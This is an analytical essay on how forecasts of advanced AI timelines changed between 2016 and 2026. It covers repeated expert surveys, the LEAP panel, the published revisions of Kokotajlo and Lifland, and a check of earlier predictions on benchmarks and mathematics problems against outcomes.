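AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has since announced them, and its full title ends "sooner than we thought". This suggests that expectations moved towards earlier dates again, although the Fusion Industry Association's headings show that a title can be a poor guide to a revision. If the HLMI date did move closer, all three revisions since 2016 have been towards earlier dates once drift is removed. We would expect this if researchers under-react, but three independent revisions would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

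## The same AI forecasters asked again, 2023 to 2026

New respondents with different views could have caused part of each revision in the AI researcher surveys. Comparing the same people's answers over time removes this effect, along with much of each person's habitual bias.

Other factors could also affect how much the forecasts changed. The respondents may all have read the same news or each other's work. Someone who has published a date may be reluctant to abandon it. Some people also drop out between surveys, and those who stay may have changed their minds either more or less than those who left.

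### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends the same people five or six forecasting questions about once a month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute looked for experts whom a policymaker might consult, such as much-cited computer scientists, leading economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Its lists held 4,013 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. Others joined, apparently mostly on a colleague's recommendation, which brought the number of experts to 339. The panel also includes 60 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public.

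Because so few people accepted, those who did could be unusual. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about advanced AI, made up 28% of the experts who answered but 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 8% of those who answered and 18% of those invited. Giving the under-represented groups more weight hardly changed the results.

Murphy and colleagues found only one earlier group of AI experts whom anyone had surveyed repeatedly, the researchers from the 2016 survey.

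### One question, nine months apart

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Answers use a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (century), agriculture at level 9 (millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. Respondents gave a probability for each level, which gives each person an average, or expected, level. The institute reports these averages for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

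| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Drift can't explain the rise, because the target year stayed at 2040 and nine months without a transformation should, if anything, have lowered the expected level slightly. The change looks modest when expressed in probabilities. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), experts first gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the century and a 32% chance that it would be at least a technology of the millennium. In 2026 those figures were 70% and 35%.

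Individual answers moved much more than the averages. Of the 264 people who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. If large rises and falls were equally likely, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. But the smaller changes must have leaned upwards too, because the large ones alone can't account for the rise in the averages. Judging by these shares, individual answers typically changed by a little under one level. An average of 264 such changes has a margin of error of about 0.1 levels, so the overall rise was probably not due to chance.

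Some of the revisions may not be responses to news. After nine months, few people remember how they spread their probability over ten levels, and someone whose views hadn't changed could easily give an answer half a level away. Many dates in Japan's tenth survey also moved between rounds only weeks apart. Panelists may also have drawn opposite conclusions from the same events. In either case, one expert's revision on this question is very weak evidence, but the average revision is informative.

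The panelists may also have influenced one another. The institute published the first answers in November 2025, so superforecasters could see that experts expected a larger impact. By the second survey, the gap between the groups had halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Delphi surveys produce this kind of convergence, and it could have happened without any news about AI.

Dropout matters less, because at least two thirds of the experts and superforecasters in the first survey (at most 399 people) answered again. Even if the missing third had not changed their forecasts, the experts' forecasts would still have risen by about 0.13 levels.

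Panelists write a reason for each forecast, but the institute's announcement of the revision includes none of these reasons, so it doesn't show which events, if any, changed their minds.

### A date with no earlier date to compare

The institute announced these results under the title *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but the question it had repeated was about impact, and the question about dates was new. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

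The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, while superforecasters gave the same chance and 2047. Nobody had asked the panel this before, so neither date shows a change. The experts' 2050 is also not a revision of the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023, because both the people and the definition were different.

The years also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave a 20% chance that it does not. Someone who gave the median answer to every question would therefore put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050. Under the same assumption, the median expert gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2065, which is a 60% chance overall. A straight line between these two points reaches 50% in about 2057.

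### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. Respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match to reality. The average expert's estimates were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as the chances of those scenarios happening.

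The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that respondents had only three scenarios to choose from. A scenario can be the closest of the three to what happens without coming true. The blogger titotal separately pointed out, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

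Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if progress turned out to be rapid, and 5% would choose it otherwise. Averaged over both outcomes, she expects a share of 22%, but the most likely share is 5%. She could reasonably answer with either number, and a reader who saw only her answer could not work out that she gave rapid progress a 20% chance.

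The institute accepted the criticism and revised its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its 2026 question about AGI still relies on a vote of the panel, but it asks for the probability that more than half will agree.

### Two forecasters who publish their reasons

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small research group, have forecast when AGI will arrive for years and explained most of their changes. In April 2025 they and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The next table gives their median dates for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is based on the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

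| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than expected |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results of the group's forecasting model and high scores on a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about what AI would still lack after mastering the benchmarks. Lifland: the model's dates |
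| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: slower progress than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: first results of a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland: the new model, with adjustments |
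| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding |

During 2025, Kokotajlo's date moved about three and a half years later. With a constant hazard, the passage of time alone would have moved it one year later.

Some of the shift to later dates came from changes in method. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2035 mainly because the group corrected its model and then replaced it. A better model is a good reason to change a forecast, but it isn't evidence that AI has slowed down.

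Kokotajlo's August revision had more to do with events. He broadly agreed with Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which relied on the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of a human expert's work. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August, but it had not. It was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. AI was therefore improving faster than before by this measure, but someone who had thought it might improve even faster had reason to choose a later date.

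Newspapers made the delay look larger than it was. As the AI Futures Project complains, the *Guardian* and others compared the scenario's 2027 date, which its authors considered the most likely year, with a later median or with the new model's output. The most likely year usually comes before the median in such forecasts, because the later possibilities stretch over decades. The press also reported dates from Lifland's settings for the model as Kokotajlo's.

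### Earlier again in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved up their forecast dates for an "automated coder", an AI so good that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements and results for three new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5.

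Kokotajlo's forecast also moved because he changed his view of how good an automated coder must be. He had assumed that it would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. If the horizon doubles every four months, that alone brings the date about six months closer, roughly a third of his revision. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the group's model for being too sensitive to such choices. Changing one of the group's 33 settings, for whether the horizon's growth itself speeds up, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

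The dates changed little in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They no longer wanted to depend on the time horizon alone, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, so they added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave almost the same date, which made him more confident. But the team had chosen many of the inputs by judgement, and conceded that they might have unconsciously favoured ones that confirmed their existing views. Kokotajlo had also partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on one of his inputs.

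They also clarified the question. From August, their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts had been unclear on this, so anyone who had allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date without having learned anything new.

### Other forecasters over the same period

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the median dates of 13 named people, FutureSearch itself and the forecasting website Metaculus. From 2023 to early 2025, most of these dates moved earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd moved their dates later, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier.

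The chart doesn't subtract drift, so part of each delay in 2025 is only drift, and the moves in 2026 are slightly more optimistic than they look. It also compares forecasts that use different definitions of AGI and rounds when they were made to four dates. The unanimous result excludes people who saw no reason to revise their forecasts in early 2026.

Metaculus can't provide the same check as the named forecasters because its crowd has no fixed membership. Users can revise their answers about general AI at any time, but the crowd's date can also change because different people are answering. Nor is Metaculus fully independent of the named forecasters. Kokotajlo's oldest recorded forecast, from 2018, was made there, as was one of Lifland's from 2020.

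At the end of the FutureSearch post, its author, who had also just moved their forecast to an earlier date, suspects that the next revision will be in the same direction. A forecaster who knew that should already have made the revision.

### One report in November 2026

The next revision did go in the same direction for several forecasters, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name this report as the biggest reason for their new dates. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that an AI company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers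 and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029.

The news surprised them. They calculated that METR's figures imply AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Such an unlikely result justifies a big revision if the measurement is sound, but it is also a reason to question the measurement.

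METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the right figure is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3 times instead of 1.7. Outsiders can't easily check which estimate is better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

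Others also revised their forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls the METR report strong evidence for earlier dates, because AI was already speeding up research more than he had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but thinks many people had been slow to react: "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." He also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

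### Responsiveness or excess movement

By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues saw a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A 65% chance would put the median date back in 2027. Kokotajlo's median was also 2027 in January 2025, before he moved it to the end of 2030.

A reversal like this is not irrational in itself. Suppose someone's chance of AGI by the end of 2029 went from 70% to 45%, then to 55% and then to 75%. In the test that compares movement with the reduction in uncertainty, the movement is 0.11 and the reduction only 0.02. But by Augenblick and Rabin's standard, the test would need about 27 such histories from forecasters who are largely independent of one another, which these forecasters are not.

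The width of a forecast in years is not a reliable measure of how much forecasters have learned. In a reply to a reader, an author at the AI Futures Project expected the group's uncertainty to shrink on average as data came in. But it could grow if AI seemed further off, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

The April and November revisions followed measurements that the forecasters named at the time, which suggests they were responding to evidence. The 2025 delays owed more to model changes and to conversations. Lifland also recalls moving his date from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he was spending time around people with earlier dates. Commenting on the April update on LessWrong, one forecaster first placed their own view between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then decided after more thought that it was closer to Lifland's, adding that "my views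 aren't that stable on reflection".

Surveys nine months apart would have missed most of these changes. Lifland's date was 2033 in July 2025 and about mid-2033 the following April, but in between it had risen by two years and then fallen back. Kokotajlo's ended up about half a year earlier than in August. LEAP asked its repeated question over almost the same period, so its small net change could hide similar swings.

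### How much depends on METR

METR's work influenced forecasters in August 2025, in early 2026 and again in November. Some of these forecasters also work at METR. Cotra, who had recently joined, decided by March that her January forecasts had been too cautious (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Jurkovic, whose argument helped persuade Kokotajlo in early 2025, co-wrote METR's latest capability update. Both are on FutureSearch's chart. Even LEAP's panel has forecast METR's time horizon.

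The measurement has also become less precise. METR put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but as Cotra notes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Kokotajlo's April revision was only slightly larger than that. A trend fitted to many models has a smaller error than the estimate for a single model, but the newest models strongly influence whether the trend seems to be speeding up. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the problem was growing.

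Forecasters who rely on the same measurements can give different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about how close those scores bring human-level AI, and it gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, but their forecasts were still four years apart in April 2026. The dates forecasters give are therefore partly separate judgements, but when a single METR result moves a dozen forecasters in the same direction, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the result itself.

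## AI forecasts that can now be checked

It is too early to check the AGI dates that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others keep revising, but many shorter-term forecasts, some by the same people, have come due. For these, we can check whether a revision moved the forecast towards the outcome and how much of the gap it closed.

The AI researcher surveys have the longest record. Since 2016 respondents have estimated dates for 32 narrow tasks, whose wording has barely changed, and in 2023 the organisers added seven more. According to AI Impacts, about 250 people gave estimates for each task that year. They estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. A public demonstration therefore gives only the latest possible date, and the task may have become feasible a year earlier.

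### Seven survey tasks

The 2016 dates for essays and for the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and a list published by Inverse. The other 2016 dates, and the years the first three tasks were achieved, come from Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, whose dates can differ by a few years from the original paper's. The middle column shows the change in average wait that Grace and colleagues list for people who named years, minus the 1.2 years between the surveys.

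| Task | 2016 date | Shift in date, 2022 to 2023 | 2023 date | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting images into unfamiliar classes | 2020 | 1.0 years later | 2033 or earlier | 2021 |
| Modelling a scene in 3D from a short video | 2026 | 0.7 years earlier | 2033 or earlier | 2021 |
| Transcribing accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 1.5 years earlier | 2033 or earlier | 2022 |
| Writing a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | none | 2033 or earlier | 2023 |
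| Matching the best Putnam contestants | 2050 | 1.7 years earlier | 2033 or earlier | 2025 |
| Proving theorems fit for a top journal | 2066 | 1.3 years later | 2045 | Partly, 2026 |
| Solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics | not asked | not asked | 2050 | 2026 |

The essay date is based on OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reports that the model earned the top grade on the American AP history exam, which includes essays. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human scored 90.

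The revisions from 2022 to 2023 contain almost no information about these tasks. Three of the six dates moved earlier, two moved later and one stayed the same, and every shift was small enough to be chance. Revisions over longer periods are more informative. Between 2016 and 2023, the Putnam date moved at least 17 years earlier, and the date for publishable theorems moved 21 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues also found in 2019 that researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. Both mathematics forecasts moved in the right direction but not far enough. The Putnam revision covered at least 17 of the 25 years between the first forecast and the outcome. In the test that compares a revision with the error left after it, a positive *β* indicates under-reaction, and *β* for the Putnam task is at most 0.5. If one counts the theorems as done in 2026, *β* for that task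 is 0.9, which means the revision covered only about half the years needed.

Some respondents seem not to have noticed that AI could already do a task. The organisers kept every old task on the list, whether or not they thought it was done. The average forecast wait for speech transcription fell by 2.7 years between the surveys, so it must have been at least 2.7 years in 2022, the year Asterisk counts the task as done. Respondents may have had a stricter standard in mind or been dating tasks outside their own specialty. If AI researchers can disagree about whether something has already happened, a difference of a year or two in the last column means little.

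### The open problem that researchers expected in 2050

Under the survey's strict wording for the last task, the machine receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans".

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because Claude had this help, the proof does not satisfy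 the survey's question on a literal reading.

Two results from OpenAI come closer to the task in the survey. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates AI's first solution of a Millennium problem to September 2026, when OpenAI announced one for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In October the company posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The survey describes nearly the same setup, in which an AI gets a list of open problems and no further help, so October 2026 is a reasonable date for the task even if proofs guided by a human are excluded. That is 24 years before the median date in the 2023 survey.

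The task of proving publishable theorems requires a machine to do it "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with the theorems. These results don't meet that requirement. OpenAI's model proved what people had asked it to prove, so the task is marked "partly" in the table.

Researchers later moved the 2050 date in the wrong direction. Todd reports that the median for the unsolved problem was about 2054 in the December 2024 edition of the survey. The time that had passed between editions would account for roughly one of the four added years. All the relevant evidence that had appeared since the previous edition was encouraging. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and in September OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The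 remaining three-year delay is well within sampling error for a question like this, so it doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic, though it does make it unlikely that they had become much more optimistic.

The LEAP panel did somewhat better in 2025, on an easier question. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The Riemann proof counts under that wording. Assuming a constant hazard, 60% by 2040 is about 6% a year, so the panel would have been very surprised by what happened in the first year but had not ruled it out. Todd, who sits on the panel and was more bullish than most of its members on other mathematics questions, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

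### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check than forecasts about tasks because the result is a number. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four tests by June of each of the next four years. Two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, became standard measures of language models. MATH consists of competition problems for school pupils, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, some at professional level. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

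| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.1% |

In one year, AI reached roughly the MATH score that the forecasters had expected for 2025. On the last test, which measures robustness rather than ability, AI did worse than they had expected.

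The MATH result depended heavily on the exact deadline. It came from Minerva, a language model that Google announced at the very end of June. The best published score until then was 6.9%, according to Google's paper on the model, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). If Steinhardt had set the deadline a week earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and readers might have concluded that forecasters exaggerate AI progress.

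By June 2023, a year after the surprise, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) compares several groups that had made or updated forecasts after Minerva. He judged that he and the Metaculus crowd had been well calibrated on both tests. The Hypermind forecasters had raised their numbers but were still far too low on MMLU. So after the same large surprise, some people revised their forecasts far enough and others did not.

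### The tournament of 2022

One of the groups in Steinhardt's comparison came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists predicted hundreds of quantities related to dangers such as nuclear war and advanced AI, and tried to persuade each other. In 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which checks the forecasts on the early questions. It gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

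| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Both groups made their forecasts around or after the time the language model Minerva appeared, so they had already seen a language model do mathematics.

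The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting green hydrogen to get cheaper much faster than it did, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group over all subjects, but did worse on AI, perhaps because they assumed that next year would look much like this one, which is a good rule for most questions about the world.

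### How long a task AI can do

In spring 2026 the LEAP panel forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year, at the stricter standard of 80% reliability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon measured was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore happened within 18 days of the survey opening.

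Nobody could have predicted that jump by extrapolating the trend. Even with a doubling time of four months, the horizon would have grown only to about 1.7 hours by 8 May. The December forecast, however, was low even compared with the trend. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already published estimated doubling times of four and 4.5 months, which would have given between 5.5 and 6.5 hours. The panel either expected a marked slowdown or distrusted the recent trend.

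The experts' answer to a related question suggests the second explanation, or that their answers were inconsistent. They expected AI to first complete an eight-hour task at 80% reliability in 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings, as does going from 3.4 to 8, but the median answers allow eight months for the first increase and more than three years for the second. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the eight-hour task, whereas in the 2022 tournament they gave later dates than the experts.

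In late October, Todd thought his forecast of about six hours by the end of the year was on track. If he is right, the panel's medians were too low by nearly half.

### Todd's scorecard

Todd's article is the broadest attempt so far to grade recent AI forecasts, and covers 18 months. He argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he includes forecasts he got wrong himself. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Advances they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

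The next table combines some of his cases with two from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). FrontierMath is a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
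| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 88% by end of 2025 (a survey of forecasters) | 81% |

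Todd's first two forecasts were too low, but they were well above the panel's average, so most of the other panellists missed by more. The two SWE-bench forecasts were too high. The score had little room left to rise by then, and the last problems in a test are often the hardest or the worst written.

*AI 2027* itself was also too fast overall. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario in February 2026 and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They raised the figure to 75% in July as more data came in. That is a good score for a scenario that many readers had thought absurd. The result also depends on the measure. In February they judged that AI's speedup of research was behind the scenario, but by November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead.

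Forecasts from prominent individuals look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five that had come due by September. Only one, Olympiad gold, came true on time. The four misses include predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site's anonymous compilers pick "the loudest public predictions", so one success in five doesn't estimate how often leaders are right. They also record a miss once the deadline passes, whereas Todd gives some credit to a prediction that comes true a few months late. His verdict on company leaders is kinder than the site's, but both may be based on much the same record.

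Todd also chose which forecasts to grade, and "almost everyone" in his title is an impression rather than a count. His evidence is stronger where the forecasts were formal and the questions were fixed in advance, as on the LEAP panel.

### Is the pattern under-reaction?

Someone may expect slow progress for years out of temperament and still respond correctly to each piece of news, so a forecast that is too low does not by itself show under-reaction.

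Todd's explanation of his own errors shows how hard it is to identify under-reaction. In early 2025 AI was improving faster than its long-run trend, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the two trends. That was sensible if both were equally likely, even though it was bound to be wrong whichever one continued. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts on related tests were all too low. He also admits to a real mistake, treating a rise in a score from 2% to 4% as less progress than a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

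Selection also exaggerates the pattern. By the end of 2026, a task forecast for 2050 can have arrived early but cannot yet be late, so the first errors to show up in long-dated forecasts are always early arrivals. Similarly, the failed AI predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data were mostly those with short waits. A fairer test counts all six of the 39 tasks that researchers in 2023 put more than ten years away, with median waits of 12 to 27 years. If each task had a constant chance of arriving each year, independent of the others, we would expect 0.7 of the six to arrive within three years, and at least one to arrive about half the time. The open mathematics problem has arrived. If the theorems also count, there have been two arrivals, which would happen about one time in seven. The mathematics results are therefore weaker evidence against the researchers' forecasts than a gap of 24 years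 suggests, unless more tasks on the list turn out to be done already.

The outcomes are also far from independent. MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad, FrontierMath, the Putnam and the open problems all measure the progress of one family of models, much of it in mathematics. They probably reflect two large surprises, the gains from bigger language models up to 2023 and the gains from models trained to reason since late 2024. If progress is equally likely to be faster or slower than forecast, two independent surprises would both be fast one time in four.

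Even so, some of the evidence is hard to explain unless forecasters under-reacted. Hypermind's forecasters were too low on MMLU in 2022, raised their forecasts, and were too low again in 2023. After a machine won Olympiad silver, the AI researchers did not forecast an earlier date for solving the open problem. In spring 2026 LEAP's experts forecast a doubling time of seven months when the published estimates were close to four. In each case the evidence was public before the forecast. So on tests of mathematics and programming since 2021, a reader would have done better by moving most groups' revised forecasts further in the same direction than by accepting them as they were. The same rule would have failed on SWE-bench in 2025, on altered images in 2022 and on hydrogen.

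These tasks may be a poor guide to the date of human-level AI. Organisers pick tasks that somebody can score, and developers can train a model on whatever a computer can score, so the record probably over-represents the things AI learns fastest. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The survey respondents also misjudged the order of events. In 2023 they expected a robot able to install the wiring in a new house about ten years before AI solved the open problem. AI has since solved the problem, but no robot yet wires houses. HLMI requires machines to be better than people at every task, so its date depends on the tasks AI learns most slowly, and few of the forecasts that can be checked so far cover those.
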